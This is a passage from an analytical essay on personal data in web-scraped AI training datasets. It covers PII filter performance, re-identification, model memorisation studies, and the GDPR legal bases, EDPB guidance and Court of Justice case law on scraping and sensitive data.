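Filters can also be weakest where the information is most sensitive. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 invented records in 25 languages. Presidio found 23% of the least sensitive items but only 7% of the most sensitive, a group that included health, religion and criminal offences. It also found only 2% of partial mentions, such as "J. Smith" for John Smith. The language models GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 74% and 77% of the most sensitive items. The records were deliberately difficult, so Presidio may do better on ordinary web pages, but it has few patterns that could match a sentence about someone's faith. Large language models cost far more to run over billions of documents than regular expressions do.

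### How many records survive

Suppose 1 million of a builder's 100 million web pages contain one phone number each. A filter with recall *r* would leave 1,000,000 × (1 − *r*) of those numbers. At the recall Presidio's standard settings achieved on Common Corpus, 400,000 to 450,000 would remain. With the added patterns, which raised recall to 85%, 150,000 would remain. Even a filter with 99% recall would leave 10,000. If a corpus of 5 billion documents, the size of FineWeb-2, contained phone numbers at the same rate, the filter with 85% recall would leave 7.5 million.

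The filter would also damage text that contains no phone numbers. At 85% recall, it correctly removes 850,000 phone numbers. If its precision were 22%, as it was for US and Canadian numbers in the Pile, it would make 3.9 million matches in total, and about 3 million of them would be ISBNs, product codes and other harmless strings.

A second filter tends to miss the same phone numbers as the first, because some formats are harder to recognise. If two filters each missed 15% of numbers independently, only 2.25% would get past both, but overlapping misses raise that share. The Common Corpus paper attributes Presidio's low score to the variety of phone number formats. The people whose numbers remain are therefore likely to be concentrated in the countries whose formats the filters' patterns cover least well.

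Filters are especially likely to leave some personal data in documents that mention many people. If a filter has a 95% chance of catching each home address, and its misses are independent, the chance that it catches all 30 addresses in a set of council minutes is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. Roughly four out of five such documents would still contain at least one resident's address.

### A passage with the name removed

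A filter can remove everything it was designed to remove and still leave a person identifiable. Here is an invented extract from the minutes of an island council:

> [Name removed] taught chemistry at the island's only secondary school until her stroke last March. She told the meeting that the new ferry timetable would stop her reaching the clinic from the old lighthouse, where she has lived since her divorce. Residents can contact her on [phone number removed].

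Any islander would know who this is. A stranger would first need to know which island it was, but corpora such as FineWeb-2 record each document's web address, and the council's would probably include the island's name. An old copy of the school's website might then list its chemistry teachers, and a local news story might say who lives in the lighthouse. Many people have taught chemistry, had a stroke or got divorced, but probably only one has done all three and lives in that lighthouse. The stranger would also learn about her health and marriage.

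To prevent this, a filter would have to detect that "chemistry", "lighthouse" and "only secondary school" identify someone in combination, although each phrase is ordinary on its own. Detecting that requires facts about the island that are not in the text. A dataset builder could delete the whole passage, but a rule strict enough to catch it would also delete a large share of local news, biography and personal writing. The legal test for anonymity is therefore whether anyone could still single out a person, not whether the names have been removed.

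### What models memorise

Personal details that survive filtering can reappear in the output of a model trained on the text. Subramani and colleagues tested this with Pythia, a family of models trained on the Pile. For each of the 483 email addresses, IP addresses and phone numbers they had confirmed by hand, they gave each model up to 80 tokens of the preceding text and checked whether it reproduced the item exactly. The largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), reproduced 13.6% of the items, and the smallest, with 160 million, reproduced 2.7%. Email addresses were the easiest to extract, and the largest model reproduced almost 20% of them.

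An ordinary user would rarely type the exact words that precede someone's email address in the training data, so these figures measure what the models retained more than what they would output in normal use. On the other hand, the Pythia models are small by current standards, and memorisation increased with size. *On the Privacy of LLMs* points out that a model can also produce a plausible email address that never appeared in its training data, so researchers have to check each address against the original text before counting it as memorised.

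Models are more likely to memorise repeated text, which is one reason dataset builders remove duplicates. The Common Pile, for example, removed both exact and near-copies of documents across all its sources. The EDPB lists deduplication among the measures that can reduce the risk of a model reproducing personal data, and such measures can count in a builder's favour if the builder relies on legitimate interest. But deduplication usually works on whole documents, so a press officer's phone number that appears at the bottom of 500 different press releases may remain in all of them.

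Models can reproduce personal data that appears only once in their training text, so removing every repeat would not be enough either. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted Enron email addresses into Wikipedia text, each exactly once, and trained models further on the result. When prompted with 25,000 short snippets of unrelated web text, the models output some of the addresses.

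The researchers could not extract some addresses soon after the model had seen them, but could once it had trained on similar ones. These made up as many as a third of the memorised addresses in some of the experiments. The researchers identified 177 such addresses and repeated the later training without the texts that shared names with them. Only 10 were still extractable. So whether a model repeats one person's address can depend on how many similar names appear in other people's data.

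These experiments added a small dataset to a model that had already been trained. *Hubble* (2025) notes that memorisation works differently in a model's initial training, which it studies by placing invented biographies in the training text. The exact rates that Borkar and colleagues found may therefore not apply to a large web corpus. Their results are still a warning to builders who plan to delete people's data only on request, because when the researchers removed some people's addresses and retrained the model, it began to reveal the addresses of others still in the data.

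## The legal basis for collecting public text

Filters leave some personal data in any large corpus, and most of them run only after a crawler has copied the pages. The builder therefore needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 for the collection itself, and public availability is not among them. The EDPB expects the builder to identify a basis before the crawl begins. An organisation that reuses text someone else scraped must also identify one.

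### Publishing is not consenting

Posting something online is not, by itself, consent under the GDPR to whatever others do with it. The GDPR defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Publishing a blog post is an affirmative action, but it indicates only that the blogger wants people to read the post. It is not specific, informed consent to the post's use in a training dataset that the blogger doesn't know about.

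Article 7 requires the controller to be able to show that each person consented, which a dataset builder who never asked them cannot do. It also requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it.

The EDPB also concludes in its draft guidelines on scraping that people who put their own data on a page anyone can open have not consented to scraping for a specific purpose, and that a missing robots.txt file "does not amount to consent" either. Recital 32 of the GDPR rules out consent by silence or inactivity. The website's operator decides whether to have a robots.txt file, and usually cannot consent on behalf of the people whose data appear on the site. *Apertus* kept a site's pages if the site's robots.txt file could not be retrieved. This was a workable way to apply opt-outs, but it did not establish anyone's consent.

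Consent is realistic for some small datasets. A linguist who wants the text of 50 blogs can ask each blogger for consent, although the bloggers cannot consent for the relatives and colleagues they write about. A company that crawls billions of pages has no relationship with most of the people whose data it collects, and some of them do not know that their data are online. The EDPB concludes that consent will most probably not be available for scraping on that scale.

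### Why contract and legal obligation rarely fit

The contract basis covers processing that is necessary for a contract with the data subject, or for steps the data subject requested before entering into one. People named on a web page rarely have a contract with the company that crawls it. A dataset builder's licence from a newspaper is a contract with the newspaper and provides no legal basis for using data about the people in its articles.

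The legal obligation basis applies when EU or national law requires the controller to process the data. No general law requires a company to build a training corpus. Company law may require a registry to publish a director's name, but someone who copies the entry cannot rely on the registry's duty.

Protecting someone's life is not a relevant basis for ordinary text datasets, and the public-task basis mainly serves public bodies, including some universities. Private developers are left with legitimate interest, which Meta relied on to train its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts.

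### A lawful and specific interest

Article 6(1)(f) allows processing of personal data only if the controller or a third party has a legitimate interest, the processing is necessary for that interest, and the interests and rights of the people concerned do not override it.

The EDPB adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) on legitimate interest on 10 November. The board rejects both the view that this basis is a last resort and the practice of choosing it automatically because it looks less demanding than the others. Controllers should assess the three conditions and document the assessment before they start processing. The draft scraping guidelines cite the 2024 consultation version of this document, so the EDPB may have to adjust them. Wery (2026), in *Intérêt légitime et RGPD*, considers the final version more flexible than its predecessor but still ambiguous in places.

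The first condition used to be controversial because some regulators doubted that making money could be a legitimate interest. In 2018 the Dutch tennis association, the KNLTB, sold its members' data to two sponsors, a sports retailer and a gambling company, which used it for advertising. The Dutch data protection authority fined the association €525,000, arguing that an interest was legitimate only if the law recognised it, which would have excluded purely commercial interests.

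The Court of Justice ruled in *KNLTB* (C-621/22) in October 2024 that a legitimate interest does not have to be established by statute, as long as it is lawful. Privacy Laws & Business' *New EDPB guidelines on legitimate interest open for comment* (2024) summarised the ruling as confirming that purely commercial interests can qualify.

The tennis association could still lose, however. The Court pointed out that the association could have asked its members before passing on their data, which would have been less intrusive. It also told the Dutch court to consider whether members could have expected the association to sell their data to a gambling company. Similarly, a dataset builder's commercial purpose is acceptable in principle, but the builder still has to meet the other two conditions.

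The Dutch authority had relied on the same theory against VoetbalTV, a company that filmed amateur football matches, and lost in court. *VoetbalTV loses €25,000 claim though court finds Dutch regulator at fault* (Rijo, 2026) reports that judges in Utrecht later held the authority's 2019 notice of the fine unlawful. The company still lost its claim for compensation because it had not given the court its contracts with the sponsors who left after the notice.

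The interest must also be clear and real, not speculative. The EDPB accepts developing a conversational assistant, detecting fraudulent content and improving the detection of threats to an information system as possible examples. If the developer of a general-purpose model does not yet know how people will use it, the EDPB recommends describing the objective of the development, including whether it is commercial, public or scientific and whether the model is for internal or external use. Someone who collects text because it might be useful one day would struggle to meet even this lenient standard.

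### Necessity, and collecting less

Under the second condition, the processing must actually serve the interest, and there must be no less intrusive way to serve it equally well. This condition overlaps with data minimisation, the Article 5 principle that a controller may use only the personal data needed for its purpose.

The EDPB says data minimisation allows developers to train on large volumes of data, provided they leave out personal data they do not need. It wants them to work out what they need before scraping, define precise collection criteria and keep an inventory of the data. They should also consider synthetic data, which is generated text that imitates real text. Filters should exclude unnecessary categories, such as bank transactions and location data, where the crawler can separate them. During and after the crawl, developers should remove recognisable items such as phone numbers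 and, where feasible, anonymise or pseudonymise what remains.

Suppose a Dutch company wants to train a chatbot that answers gardening questions. It could crawl every address ending in .nl, which would also bring in court reports, obituaries and school newsletters. Or it could crawl only gardening sites and forums, and discard usernames and signatures. If the chatbot would work as well with the smaller crawl, the larger one is not necessary.

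The argument is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because its users may ask about court procedure or want help with an obituary. The developer can reasonably say that the model needs examples of both, but that doesn't mean it needs the home address of everyone in them. Şilcenco and colleagues showed that removing personal details can be a modest change. They left reviewers' names out of their shop reviews, and a model can learn whether a review is favourable without knowing who wrote it.

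How strict the necessity condition is depends on what counts as working "equally well". If developers could meet it just by answering that more data makes a slightly better model, it would exclude almost nothing. But a less intrusive method that produces a much worse model is not an equally effective alternative. Developers could train small models on the filtered and unfiltered text and compare the results, which would be more convincing evidence than a general statement that AI needs data.

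Developers often produce synthetic data with a language model that was probably trained on web text. Using synthetic data may avoid copying that text again, but whoever trained the model still needed a legal basis.

Privacy World, the privacy blog of the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, objects that the EDPB expects precise criteria and filters before a crawl, even though it acknowledges that the operator of an unrestricted crawler may not know what personal data it is collecting. The criticism is fair for individual pages, but a builder can learn a lot about a corpus from a sample. Hong and colleagues found passports and résumés by examining 0.1% of an image dataset, and a builder could run a similar trial before a full crawl. If the trial shows that the builder cannot tell what the crawl would collect, that is a reason to narrow the crawl.

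### What goes into the balance

Most builders are likely to have trouble with the third condition, the balancing test. According to PPC Land, a digital marketing news site, most controllers in an EDPB digest of cross-border decisions on legitimate interest had difficulty at this stage.

Public availability matters legally when a dataset builder relies on legitimate interest, which requires balancing the builder's interests against people's rights. Spain once let companies use personal data on this basis without consent only if the data appeared in public sources. In *ASNEF* (2011), the Court of Justice held that EU law did not allow such a rule, because a member state may not decide the outcome of that balance in advance for whole categories of data. But the Court accepted that processing may interfere less seriously with people's rights when the data already appear in public sources. Public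 availability therefore counts in the builder's favour, but other factors can outweigh it.

The more private the information, the more weight the EDPB gives to the interests of the people it describes. This applies to financial and location data as well as to the special categories in Article 9. Data about children count especially heavily because Article 6(1)(f) specifically mentions children.

The scale of the collection also matters. A single crawl can cover millions of people and text from many years, because people rarely delete what they publish. The EDPB is concerned that indiscriminate collection may make people feel watched and discourage them from speaking freely. Someone who wrote under a pseudonym may fear that a model connected to a search tool could help others identify them.

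The controller then has to consider how the processing may affect people and how likely those effects are. Even people who know about scraping find it hard to keep their data away from crawlers, and developers cannot easily delete one person's data from a trained model.

The controller must also ask what the people in the data could reasonably expect. The EDPB accepts that many people now know others may collect what they post, but it does not accept that they expect this in every situation, for every purpose and for all kinds of data. A privacy notice is relevant but does not create a reasonable expectation by itself, since otherwise a company could make any use of data expected just by announcing it.

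Whether the GDPR permits collecting public text can depend on who published it and where. The EDPB considers people generally more likely to expect reuse of data they made visible to everyone themselves. An author is therefore more likely to expect reuse of an article on an open blog than of a social media post with restricted access. The person's age and public role also matter, so a minister's speech and a teenager's forum post call for different treatment even if both are equally easy to find.

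A website's restrictions on scraping count against a company that scrapes it anyway, because people who know that the site uses robots.txt or a CAPTCHA (a test meant to be easy for humans and hard for programs) are less likely to expect scraping.

The gardening company would have a good case for collecting a post about slugs from an open forum that allows crawlers. Its case would be weaker for a post in the same thread that names a neighbour and describes his drinking, because the neighbour did not write the post and may never have seen it, and the information is of no use for the chatbot.

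### Safeguards that change the result

If the balance initially favours the data subjects, the controller can try to change it with mitigating measures. The EDPB suggests measures such as publishing an updated list of scraped websites, limiting the crawl to certain time periods and replacing names with placeholders during training. The controller could also offer an opt-out list before collection, where people identify themselves on particular platforms so that the crawler can skip their data.

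The EDPB also recommends restricting the crawl to freely accessible data, which excludes pages behind a login. A builder who collects only public text has therefore already taken this measure. But some social networks send scraping programs information that an ordinary browser does not receive, such as exact timestamps or access statistics. The EDPB suggests leaving this information out even when it is freely accessible, because users cannot be expected to know about it.

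Only measures that go beyond the controller's existing legal duties count as mitigation. The EDPB does not apply this distinction very clearly, since it lists the prompt deletion of unnecessary personal data as a mitigating measure even though the minimisation principle already forbids keeping such data. A cautious dataset builder would not count the same filter both as evidence of necessity and as mitigation in the balancing test.

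### The EDPB's examples

Four examples in the EDPB's draft show how it would apply the test, and two of them, Examples 4 and 5, concern what users can reasonably expect. In Example 4, a freely accessible platform does not prohibit scraping and tells its users that it may happen, so someone who uploads data there can reasonably expect others to scrape it to develop AI models. In Example 5, the platform uses robots.txt and CAPTCHAs and expressly states that it does not allow AI development with its users' data, so users cannot reasonably expect scraping for that purpose.

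Many websites fall between these two examples. A local history society's site may have no robots.txt file and no statement about scraping, perhaps because its volunteers never considered it. The builder then has to rely on the other factors.

In Example 6, the EDPB says that public availability is not enough for an organisation to rely on legitimate interest. The organisation collects many publicly available voice recordings to develop and sell a voice generator, but takes no additional measures to protect the data or to limit unlawful or malicious reuse.

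Example 7 is the strongest official support for the builders' claim. It concerns an organisation that develops a generative AI system for text, and the EDPB concludes that "the balancing test may generally be considered as met". The organisation in the example does all of the following:

1. It uses only data from freely and publicly accessible online sources.
2. It uses only content that the data subjects themselves have manifestly made public.
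3. It excludes content protected by copyright, apart from content whose rights holders have not objected to text and data mining (the automated analysis of large amounts of text or data).
4. It takes measures to limit how much the model memorises and reproduces.
5. It restricts the generation of problematic content through technical or contractual measures.
6. It makes it easier for people to exercise their rights when re-identification is possible.
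7. It clearly indicates its data sources in a public privacy policy.

A builder who says that a dataset contains "only publicly available information" claims to meet the first condition, that the data are public. The second condition is far harder to meet because it depends on who published the data and whether that person meant everyone to see them. A crawler can check whether a page opens without a password, but it can't check whether each person mentioned on the page chose to be there.

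The five sample documents all meet the first condition, but none of them clearly meets the second in full.

| Document | Did the data subjects manifestly make the content public? | Result under Example 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal blog | The author did, but her husband or doctor did not | Fails for the people she mentions |
| Local news report | No, the newspaper published it | Fails |
| Council minutes in PDF | No, the council published them | Fails |
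| Forum thread | Members probably did for their own posts on an open forum, but not for other people | Fails for the people they mention |
| Company-register entry | No, the law required publication | Fails |

The blog could pass if its author wrote only about herself, and so could the forum thread if its members discussed only their own experiences. A corpus of only such pages would be much smaller than an ordinary web crawl and would contain little journalism and few official records, which builders tend to regard as among the safest sources.

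A collection that does not match Example 7 can still be lawful. The example describes one situation in which the balance will generally favour the developer, and in any other situation the builder has to carry out the test from the beginning. For the register entry, the builder could argue that a director's name and business address reveal little about her private life. The argument for the council minutes is weaker. A language model can learn how councils discuss bus routes without the residents' home addresses, so those addresses fail the necessity condition before the builder reaches the balance. For the news report, a favourable balance would not be enough, because Article 10 separately restricts data about convictions.

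Example 7 also covers only the balancing test. A builder who meets all seven conditions must still have a legitimate interest and show that the processing is necessary for it. The blogger's illness also raises a separate question under Article 9.

### France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom

National authorities apply the same three conditions but start from different assumptions. The French authority, the CNIL, is fairly permissive. According to its guidance *The legal basis of legitimate interest* (2026), scraping is not unlawful in itself, and developers generally base it on legitimate interest. They must take certain measures and may need additional safeguards. The CNIL has accepted scraping to search the internet for leaked information, under strict safeguards. It has also found that public authorities need a specific law for some scraping, particularly to detect offences. It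 would like legislators to write rules specifically for scraping.

The Dutch authority took a much stricter position in May 2024, when its guidance said that scraping by companies and private individuals was almost always illegal. It said people were wrong to think that scraping is allowed because everyone can already see the information. It accepted some narrowly targeted scraping, such as a company monitoring news sites for reports about itself. The authority reasoned partly that purely commercial interests could not be legitimate, but the Court rejected that view five months later in *KNLTB*. The ruling makes "almost always" harder to defend, but the authority's concerns about necessity and the balance of interests remain.

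The UK has its own version of the GDPR, so its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), is not bound by the EDPB. In December 2024 the ICO concluded that legitimate interest was the only available legal basis for training generative AI on scraped data under current practice. It called scraping "invisible processing" because people do not know about it, and expected developers to explain why they could not get data in other ways. The ICO had earlier assumed that developers needed large-scale scraping, but changed its view after receiving evidence of alternatives in a consultation, such as licensing data from publishers who collect it openly.

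These positions would lead to different results for the same dataset. In France, a builder with good safeguards would probably spend most of its effort documenting them. The ICO would first ask why the builder had not licensed the text. Most commercial builders would have failed the first condition in the Dutch guidance of 2024.

The EDPB's guidelines are meant to reduce such differences within the EU, but authorities will still have considerable discretion. Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of the digital rights network EDRi told Euronews (2024) that the discretion allowed by an earlier EDPB opinion on AI models could lead to inconsistent enforcement. The same could happen here, because authorities can agree on this test's many factors and still reach different conclusions.

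### Is the draft too lenient?

In comments submitted on 30 October 2026, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, urged the EDPB to state more firmly when developers cannot legally scrape for AI training, which in its view is "nearly always". EPIC also objected to the draft guidelines' exclusion of data brokers that scrape and sell datasets without intending to train AI themselves. The recommendations about what to do before scraping would therefore not apply to these brokers.

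The GDPR applies to data brokers even if these guidelines do not. A developer who buys their data also needs its own legal basis, and cannot establish one without knowing something about how the broker collected the text. But as EPIC points out, once a broker has scraped indiscriminately, even a careful buyer can only filter its own copy and cannot undo the original collection.

A near-total prohibition is harder to defend. *ASNEF* suggests that nobody may decide the balance of interests in advance for an entire category of data, and some scraping, as in the gardening forum example, has little effect on anyone. EPIC's view is more persuasive for unrestricted crawls of the whole web, because their operators can rarely say who published the data or what the people concerned expected.

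Privacy World gives another reason to think the draft is lenient, though it questions the test's consistency rather than seeking a ban. The EDPB lets developers improve their position in the balancing test with measures that prevent a model from revealing personal data. Output filters only hide the data, which remain in the model. In the blog's view, such measures show how hard the controller has tried but do not reduce the interference with people's rights.

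The balancing test weighs the likelihood of harm as well as people's interest in controlling their data. A filter that stops a model from giving out someone's phone number protects that person from unwanted calls. Some of the EDPB's other measures, such as removing duplicates, apply before training. A developer who relies only on output filters has a weaker case than one who has also reduced the personal data in the training text.

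### Is robots.txt a good legal test?

Industry critics have focused on the role of robots.txt. In Zyte's *Why Europe’s new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark*, the company's chief legal officer, Sally-Anne Hinfey, argues that the draft guidelines make this technical file almost decisive. Zyte sells scraping tools, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its arguments deserve an answer.

Robots.txt began as a voluntary way of managing automated traffic, and it cannot distinguish personal data from other content, such as opening hours. Most people also do not control it. The operator of a social network chooses the settings for millions of users, some of whom may want as many readers and programs as possible to find their posts. Zyte objects to treating the operator's choice as the users' own. It also warns that the rule could create accidental monopolies, because a large platform could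 shut out other developers while keeping its own access to its users' posts.

The EDPB could reply that its test concerns what users expect, not what they have chosen. A person who joins a platform that says it blocks AI scrapers can reasonably expect that they won't collect her data, even if she had no say in the policy. Example 5 does not depend on robots.txt alone, because the platform also uses CAPTCHAs and makes an express statement. The EDPB also gives weight to robots.txt in the balancing test only if users know about the restriction.

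This reply works less well for the section on data minimisation, where the EDPB tells developers to exclude sites that clearly oppose scraping, without mentioning what users know. Whether a developer needs someone's data does not depend on the site's crawler settings. An operator may block crawlers to save bandwidth, and a site without a robots.txt file may contain thousands of home addresses. The final guidelines would be clearer if they treated robots.txt only as evidence of expectations.

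Zyte also sees a tension in the draft, because the absence of a robots.txt file does not amount to consent but the presence of one counts against the scraper. The two positions are compatible because consent requires a positive act by the data subject, while people's expectations can come from anything they know about a site, including its robots.txt file.

Wouter Seinen of the law firm Pinsent Masons says the draft gives more certainty to platforms trying to prevent unauthorised AI training on their users' content. That may protect the users too, but a platform can block outside scrapers for commercial reasons and still train on the same posts itself.

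### Copyright inside the balancing test

Rights holders can also use robots.txt to object to text and data mining under EU copyright law, which helps explain why people confuse copyright with data protection. The third condition of Example 7 brings those objections into the GDPR's balancing test. Privacy World doubts that data protection authorities are competent to judge them. Civil courts decide whether a scraper has infringed a website's rights, often after examining licences and contracts that a data protection authority does not have. The EU's AI Act also tasks the European Commission's AI Office with supervising how providers of general-purpose models respect these objections.

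The EDPB includes copyright because an interest must be lawful to be legitimate. But copyright and data protection usually protect different people. The newspaper owns the copyright in the report about the convicted man and could let the builder copy it, but that permission would not give the builder a legal basis for using the man's data. Similarly, a council could release its minutes under an open licence with every resident's address still in them. A nineteenth-century parish history may raise neither issue, because it may be free of copyright and contain no data about living people.

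## Health, politics and other sensitive data in public pages

Article 9 of the GDPR requires one of ten exceptions, on top of a legal basis, for processing special categories of data. These categories include health, politics, religion, philosophical beliefs, ethnic origin, trade union membership, sex life, sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone. Legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions. A company relying on it therefore cannot collect a stranger's diagnosis unless an exception also applies, even if the model would be useful, the crawl is necessary and the balance of interests favours the company.

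### How ordinary facts become sensitive

Some sensitive data are obvious, such as the mention of a colleague's injured foot that the Court of Justice treated as health data in *Lindqvist*. But a text can also fall under Article 9 without stating anything sensitive.

Lithuanian law required the heads of organisations that received public money to declare their private interests, including details of their spouse, cohabitee or partner. An ethics commission put most of each declaration online. A Lithuanian court pointed out that readers could work out someone's sexual orientation from the partner's name. In *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), which lawyers usually call *OT*, the Court of Justice held that publishing data of this kind counts as processing special categories of personal data.

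Part of the dispute was about the wording of Article 9, which covers data "revealing" ethnic origin, opinions or beliefs, but data "concerning" health, sex life or sexual orientation. The Court refused to read "concerning" as requiring a more direct link, which would have put a partner's name outside the ban because the name is not itself about anyone's sex life. It noted that the GDPR defines health data as data that "reveal" information about someone's health, and reasoned that a narrow reading would undermine the extra protection meant for sensitive data.

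The declarations were official documents that a statute required to be published online. The Court nevertheless held that naming the partners went beyond what was strictly necessary to prevent corruption, and that EU law did not allow the statute to require it. A dataset builder who had crawled the commission's website would have copied sensitive data that the state should not have published.

Under *OT*, much ordinary writing contains special-category data. A restaurant review that mentions the chef and his husband reveals the sexual orientation of two men. Council minutes may record that a resident asked for a wheelchair ramp at her front door. An entry in a company register can suggest someone's religion if the company runs a mosque.

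The judgment sets no threshold for how strong the inference must be. A partner's name often reveals a person's sexual orientation, whereas a surname is weak evidence of ethnic origin. If every weak inference counted, almost any page that names someone would contain special-category data, and the ordinary rules for less sensitive data would cover very little. Counting only inferences that a reader could draw with some confidence would be more sensible, but a dataset builder cannot be sure that a court would adopt that limit.

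The ban on processing special-category data applies whether or not the information is correct and whether or not the controller meant to obtain it. The Court of Justice held this in 2023 in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21). The case arose after Germany's competition authority objected in 2019 to Facebook collecting data about its users' visits to other websites and linking it to their accounts. The ban also protects people who do not use the service. A false rumour on a forum about a neighbour's drinking problem can therefore be special-category data, and a developer who scraped the thread only to teach a model informal German has still processed it.

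### "Manifestly made public by the data subject"

The exception closest to the builders' claim is Article 9(2)(e), which lifts the ban for data that are "manifestly made public by the data subject". In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the Court interpreted this provision strictly because it is an exception to a prohibition.

The words *by the data subject* mean that people can lift the ban only for data about themselves. If a woman writes on an open blog that her brother has schizophrenia, her post does not lift the ban, because he did not choose to publish the information.

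*Made public* means accessible to an unlimited number of people. The Court held that merely visiting a website connected with a special category, such as a support site for people with a particular illness, does not make the visit public. At most, the visitor can expect the site's operator to know about the visit and, with the visitor's explicit consent, to tell certain third parties.

The Court reads *manifestly* to require that the person explicitly intended to make the data accessible to the general public and showed this by a clear affirmative action. If a site has privacy settings, the user must have chosen the public one with full knowledge of the facts. If it has none, the site must have told users beforehand that anyone could see what they entered, and they must have explicitly consented to that.

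The builder must show that the exception applies, but a crawler cannot detect whether an author chose to post publicly or never found the private setting.

This makes the sample forum thread harder to defend than it was under the balancing test. Suppose a member of an old forum with no privacy settings describes her depression. She presumably knows that strangers can read the post, since she reads strangers' posts herself. But the Court requires express information and explicit consent, and a builder would struggle to prove either for a forum whose sign-up page disappeared years ago. The Court's wording covers any information that users voluntarily enter into a website, even if one could argue that the judges were thinking of "Like" buttons and login forms, whose effects are hard to foresee, rather than written posts.

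*GC and Others* (C-136/17), a 2019 case about Google, is more helpful to builders. The Court of Justice held that a search engine that links to a page can rely on the exception, as can the page's publisher. A builder who copies the page can presumably also rely on the author's choice to publish, if the builder complies with the rest of the GDPR. The author may still object to the copying on grounds relating to her own situation.

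### What a public statement does not permit

Someone who publicly discloses a sensitive fact does not thereby allow others to use all other data about them on the same subject. The privacy campaigner Maximilian Schrems mentioned his homosexuality at a public panel discussion in Vienna in February 2019, to criticise Facebook's use of personal data. The organisers streamed the discussion, and a recording later appeared as a podcast and on the European Commission's YouTube channel. Schrems had never mentioned his sexual orientation on his Facebook profile, but Meta could identify his interest in the subject from data about his activity on other sites and apps.

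The Austrian courts asked whether the statement allowed Meta to use that information for personalised advertising. According to Mondaq's summary of Advocate General Rantos's opinion in *Maximilian Schrems v Meta Platforms Ireland Limited* (2024), the exception has an objective condition, that the data are manifestly public, and a subjective one, that the data subject made them so.

The Court of Justice accepted that Schrems might have manifestly made his sexual orientation public through a statement he made, and left the Austrian Supreme Court to decide whether he had. According to the Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-446/21* (2024), such a statement lets a controller process the disclosed data if it complies with the rest of the GDPR, but does not authorise the processing of other data about the person's sexual orientation.

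The distinction between the data someone disclosed and other data on the same subject should also apply to a crawl, even though the case concerned profile-based advertising and most text datasets do not gather everything about one person in one place. A dataset builder could argue that the exception covers a transcript of the panel discussion, but it would not cover a former classmate's post about whom Schrems used to date.

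The clearest case for the exception for data that people have manifestly made public themselves is a blogger who writes about her own illness. She publishes under her real name, on a site she controls, and evidently wants strangers to read about it. If her cousin posts the same diagnosis on his own blog, the exception does not apply unless she had already made it public. If she had, a dataset builder could argue that the cousin only repeated public information, but the builder would first have to know about her post. That argument would not cover anything the cousin added, such as the name of her medication.

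Her own post may also disclose more than she is entitled to make public. If the illness is hereditary, the post reveals something about the health of her children, who have published nothing. The exception can therefore cover only part of a page, and a filter that keeps or deletes whole pages cannot separate that part from the rest.

The exception is easier to apply to political opinions. A party leader who posts an attack on a rival's tax policy manifestly makes a political opinion public, so there is a strong case that Article 9 allows a corpus of such posts. The case is weaker for the names on a paper petition that a campaign group later scanned and put online.

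### Crimes and convictions

Data about criminal convictions, like those in the sample news report, fall under Article 10. It allows processing only under the control of an official authority, or when EU or national law authorises the processing and provides appropriate safeguards. Article 10 has no exception for information that people publish about themselves, so the restriction still applies to a former prisoner's blog about his own sentence unless national law provides otherwise.

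In *GC and Others*, the Court held that the restriction covers information about an investigation or a trial, even if nobody ever proves that the person committed the offence. Investigators had questioned one of the applicants, BH, about the funding of a French political party. The investigation opened in 1995, and the proceedings against him ended without a trial in 2010. Most of the articles that Google showed under his name dated from the start of the investigation, so they did not mention how the case had ended. A crawl of news archives would collect many articles like these.

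The newspaper can rely on the exemptions that member states must provide for journalism where these are needed to protect freedom of expression. The builder normally cannot, because training a language model is not usually journalism, for the reasons that counted against the tax-data companies in *Satamedia*. The builder would have to find a national law that authorises the processing, and these laws may differ between countries. The Court suggested that national law may contain suitable safeguards where public authorities have lawfully disclosed the information. Using a court's own published judgment may therefore be easier to justify than using a newspaper's account of it.

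The Court also pointed out that processing accurate data can be lawful at first but become unlawful once the data are no longer necessary or relevant for the purpose. Keeping a named shoplifter's conviction in a corpus is therefore harder to defend 25 years after the trial than in the week of the trial.

### The search-engine case

Applied literally, Articles 9 and 10 would make it impossible to run an ordinary search engine, because search engines index pages about illnesses, affairs and crimes without checking who published them. The Court addressed this problem in *GC and Others*.

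Four people asked Google to remove links from the results for their names. One link led to a satirical photomontage about a local politician's alleged relationship with the mayor she worked for. Another led to an article that named a former press officer of the Church of Scientology. The other two requests, including BH's, concerned reports of criminal proceedings. Google refused all four requests, and the CNIL closed the complaints that followed. The applicants then took the case to France's highest administrative court, which referred it to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

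The Court held that search engine operators must comply with Articles 9 and 10, but only within their "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". Google is responsible for displaying a link to a page when a user searches for a person's name, but not for the existence of the page if someone else published it. The prohibition therefore applies to the link, and only once the person has asked Google to remove it and Google has to check the request, so Google does not have to search its index for sensitive pages in advance.

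The Court limited when the ban on processing sensitive data applies to a search engine, but it did not explain what makes indexing before that point lawful. The European Law Blog's *GC & others vs CNIL and Google* (2019) notes that nobody has ever established which exception Google relies on when it processes such data.

### The EDPB's four conditions

The EDPB thinks the same reasoning can sometimes help a company that scrapes text to train a model. Its draft guidelines require the controller to check, case by case, that:

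1. its processing has relevant similarities with a search engine's;
2. any special-category data are incidental and residual, and it does not process them intentionally;
3. it is difficult or impossible to tell whether and to what extent the processing includes such data, and therefore to keep them out;
4. it takes measures, within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities, to prevent such data from spreading.

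A footnote to the draft defines incidental and residual collection as collection that the controller does not intend but that happens to some extent despite measures to prevent it. A dataset builder that took no such measures therefore cannot call the diagnoses in its corpus incidental, even if it did not intend to collect them.

The fourth condition involves duties throughout the life of the model.

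| Stage | What the controller must do, at a minimum |
|---|---|
| Before collection | Set precise criteria, apply filters against special categories, and exclude types of website that structurally contain sensitive data or data about vulnerable people |
| After collection | Delete special-category data immediately or as soon as it identifies them, including when a data subject's request plausibly indicates that the data are sensitive |
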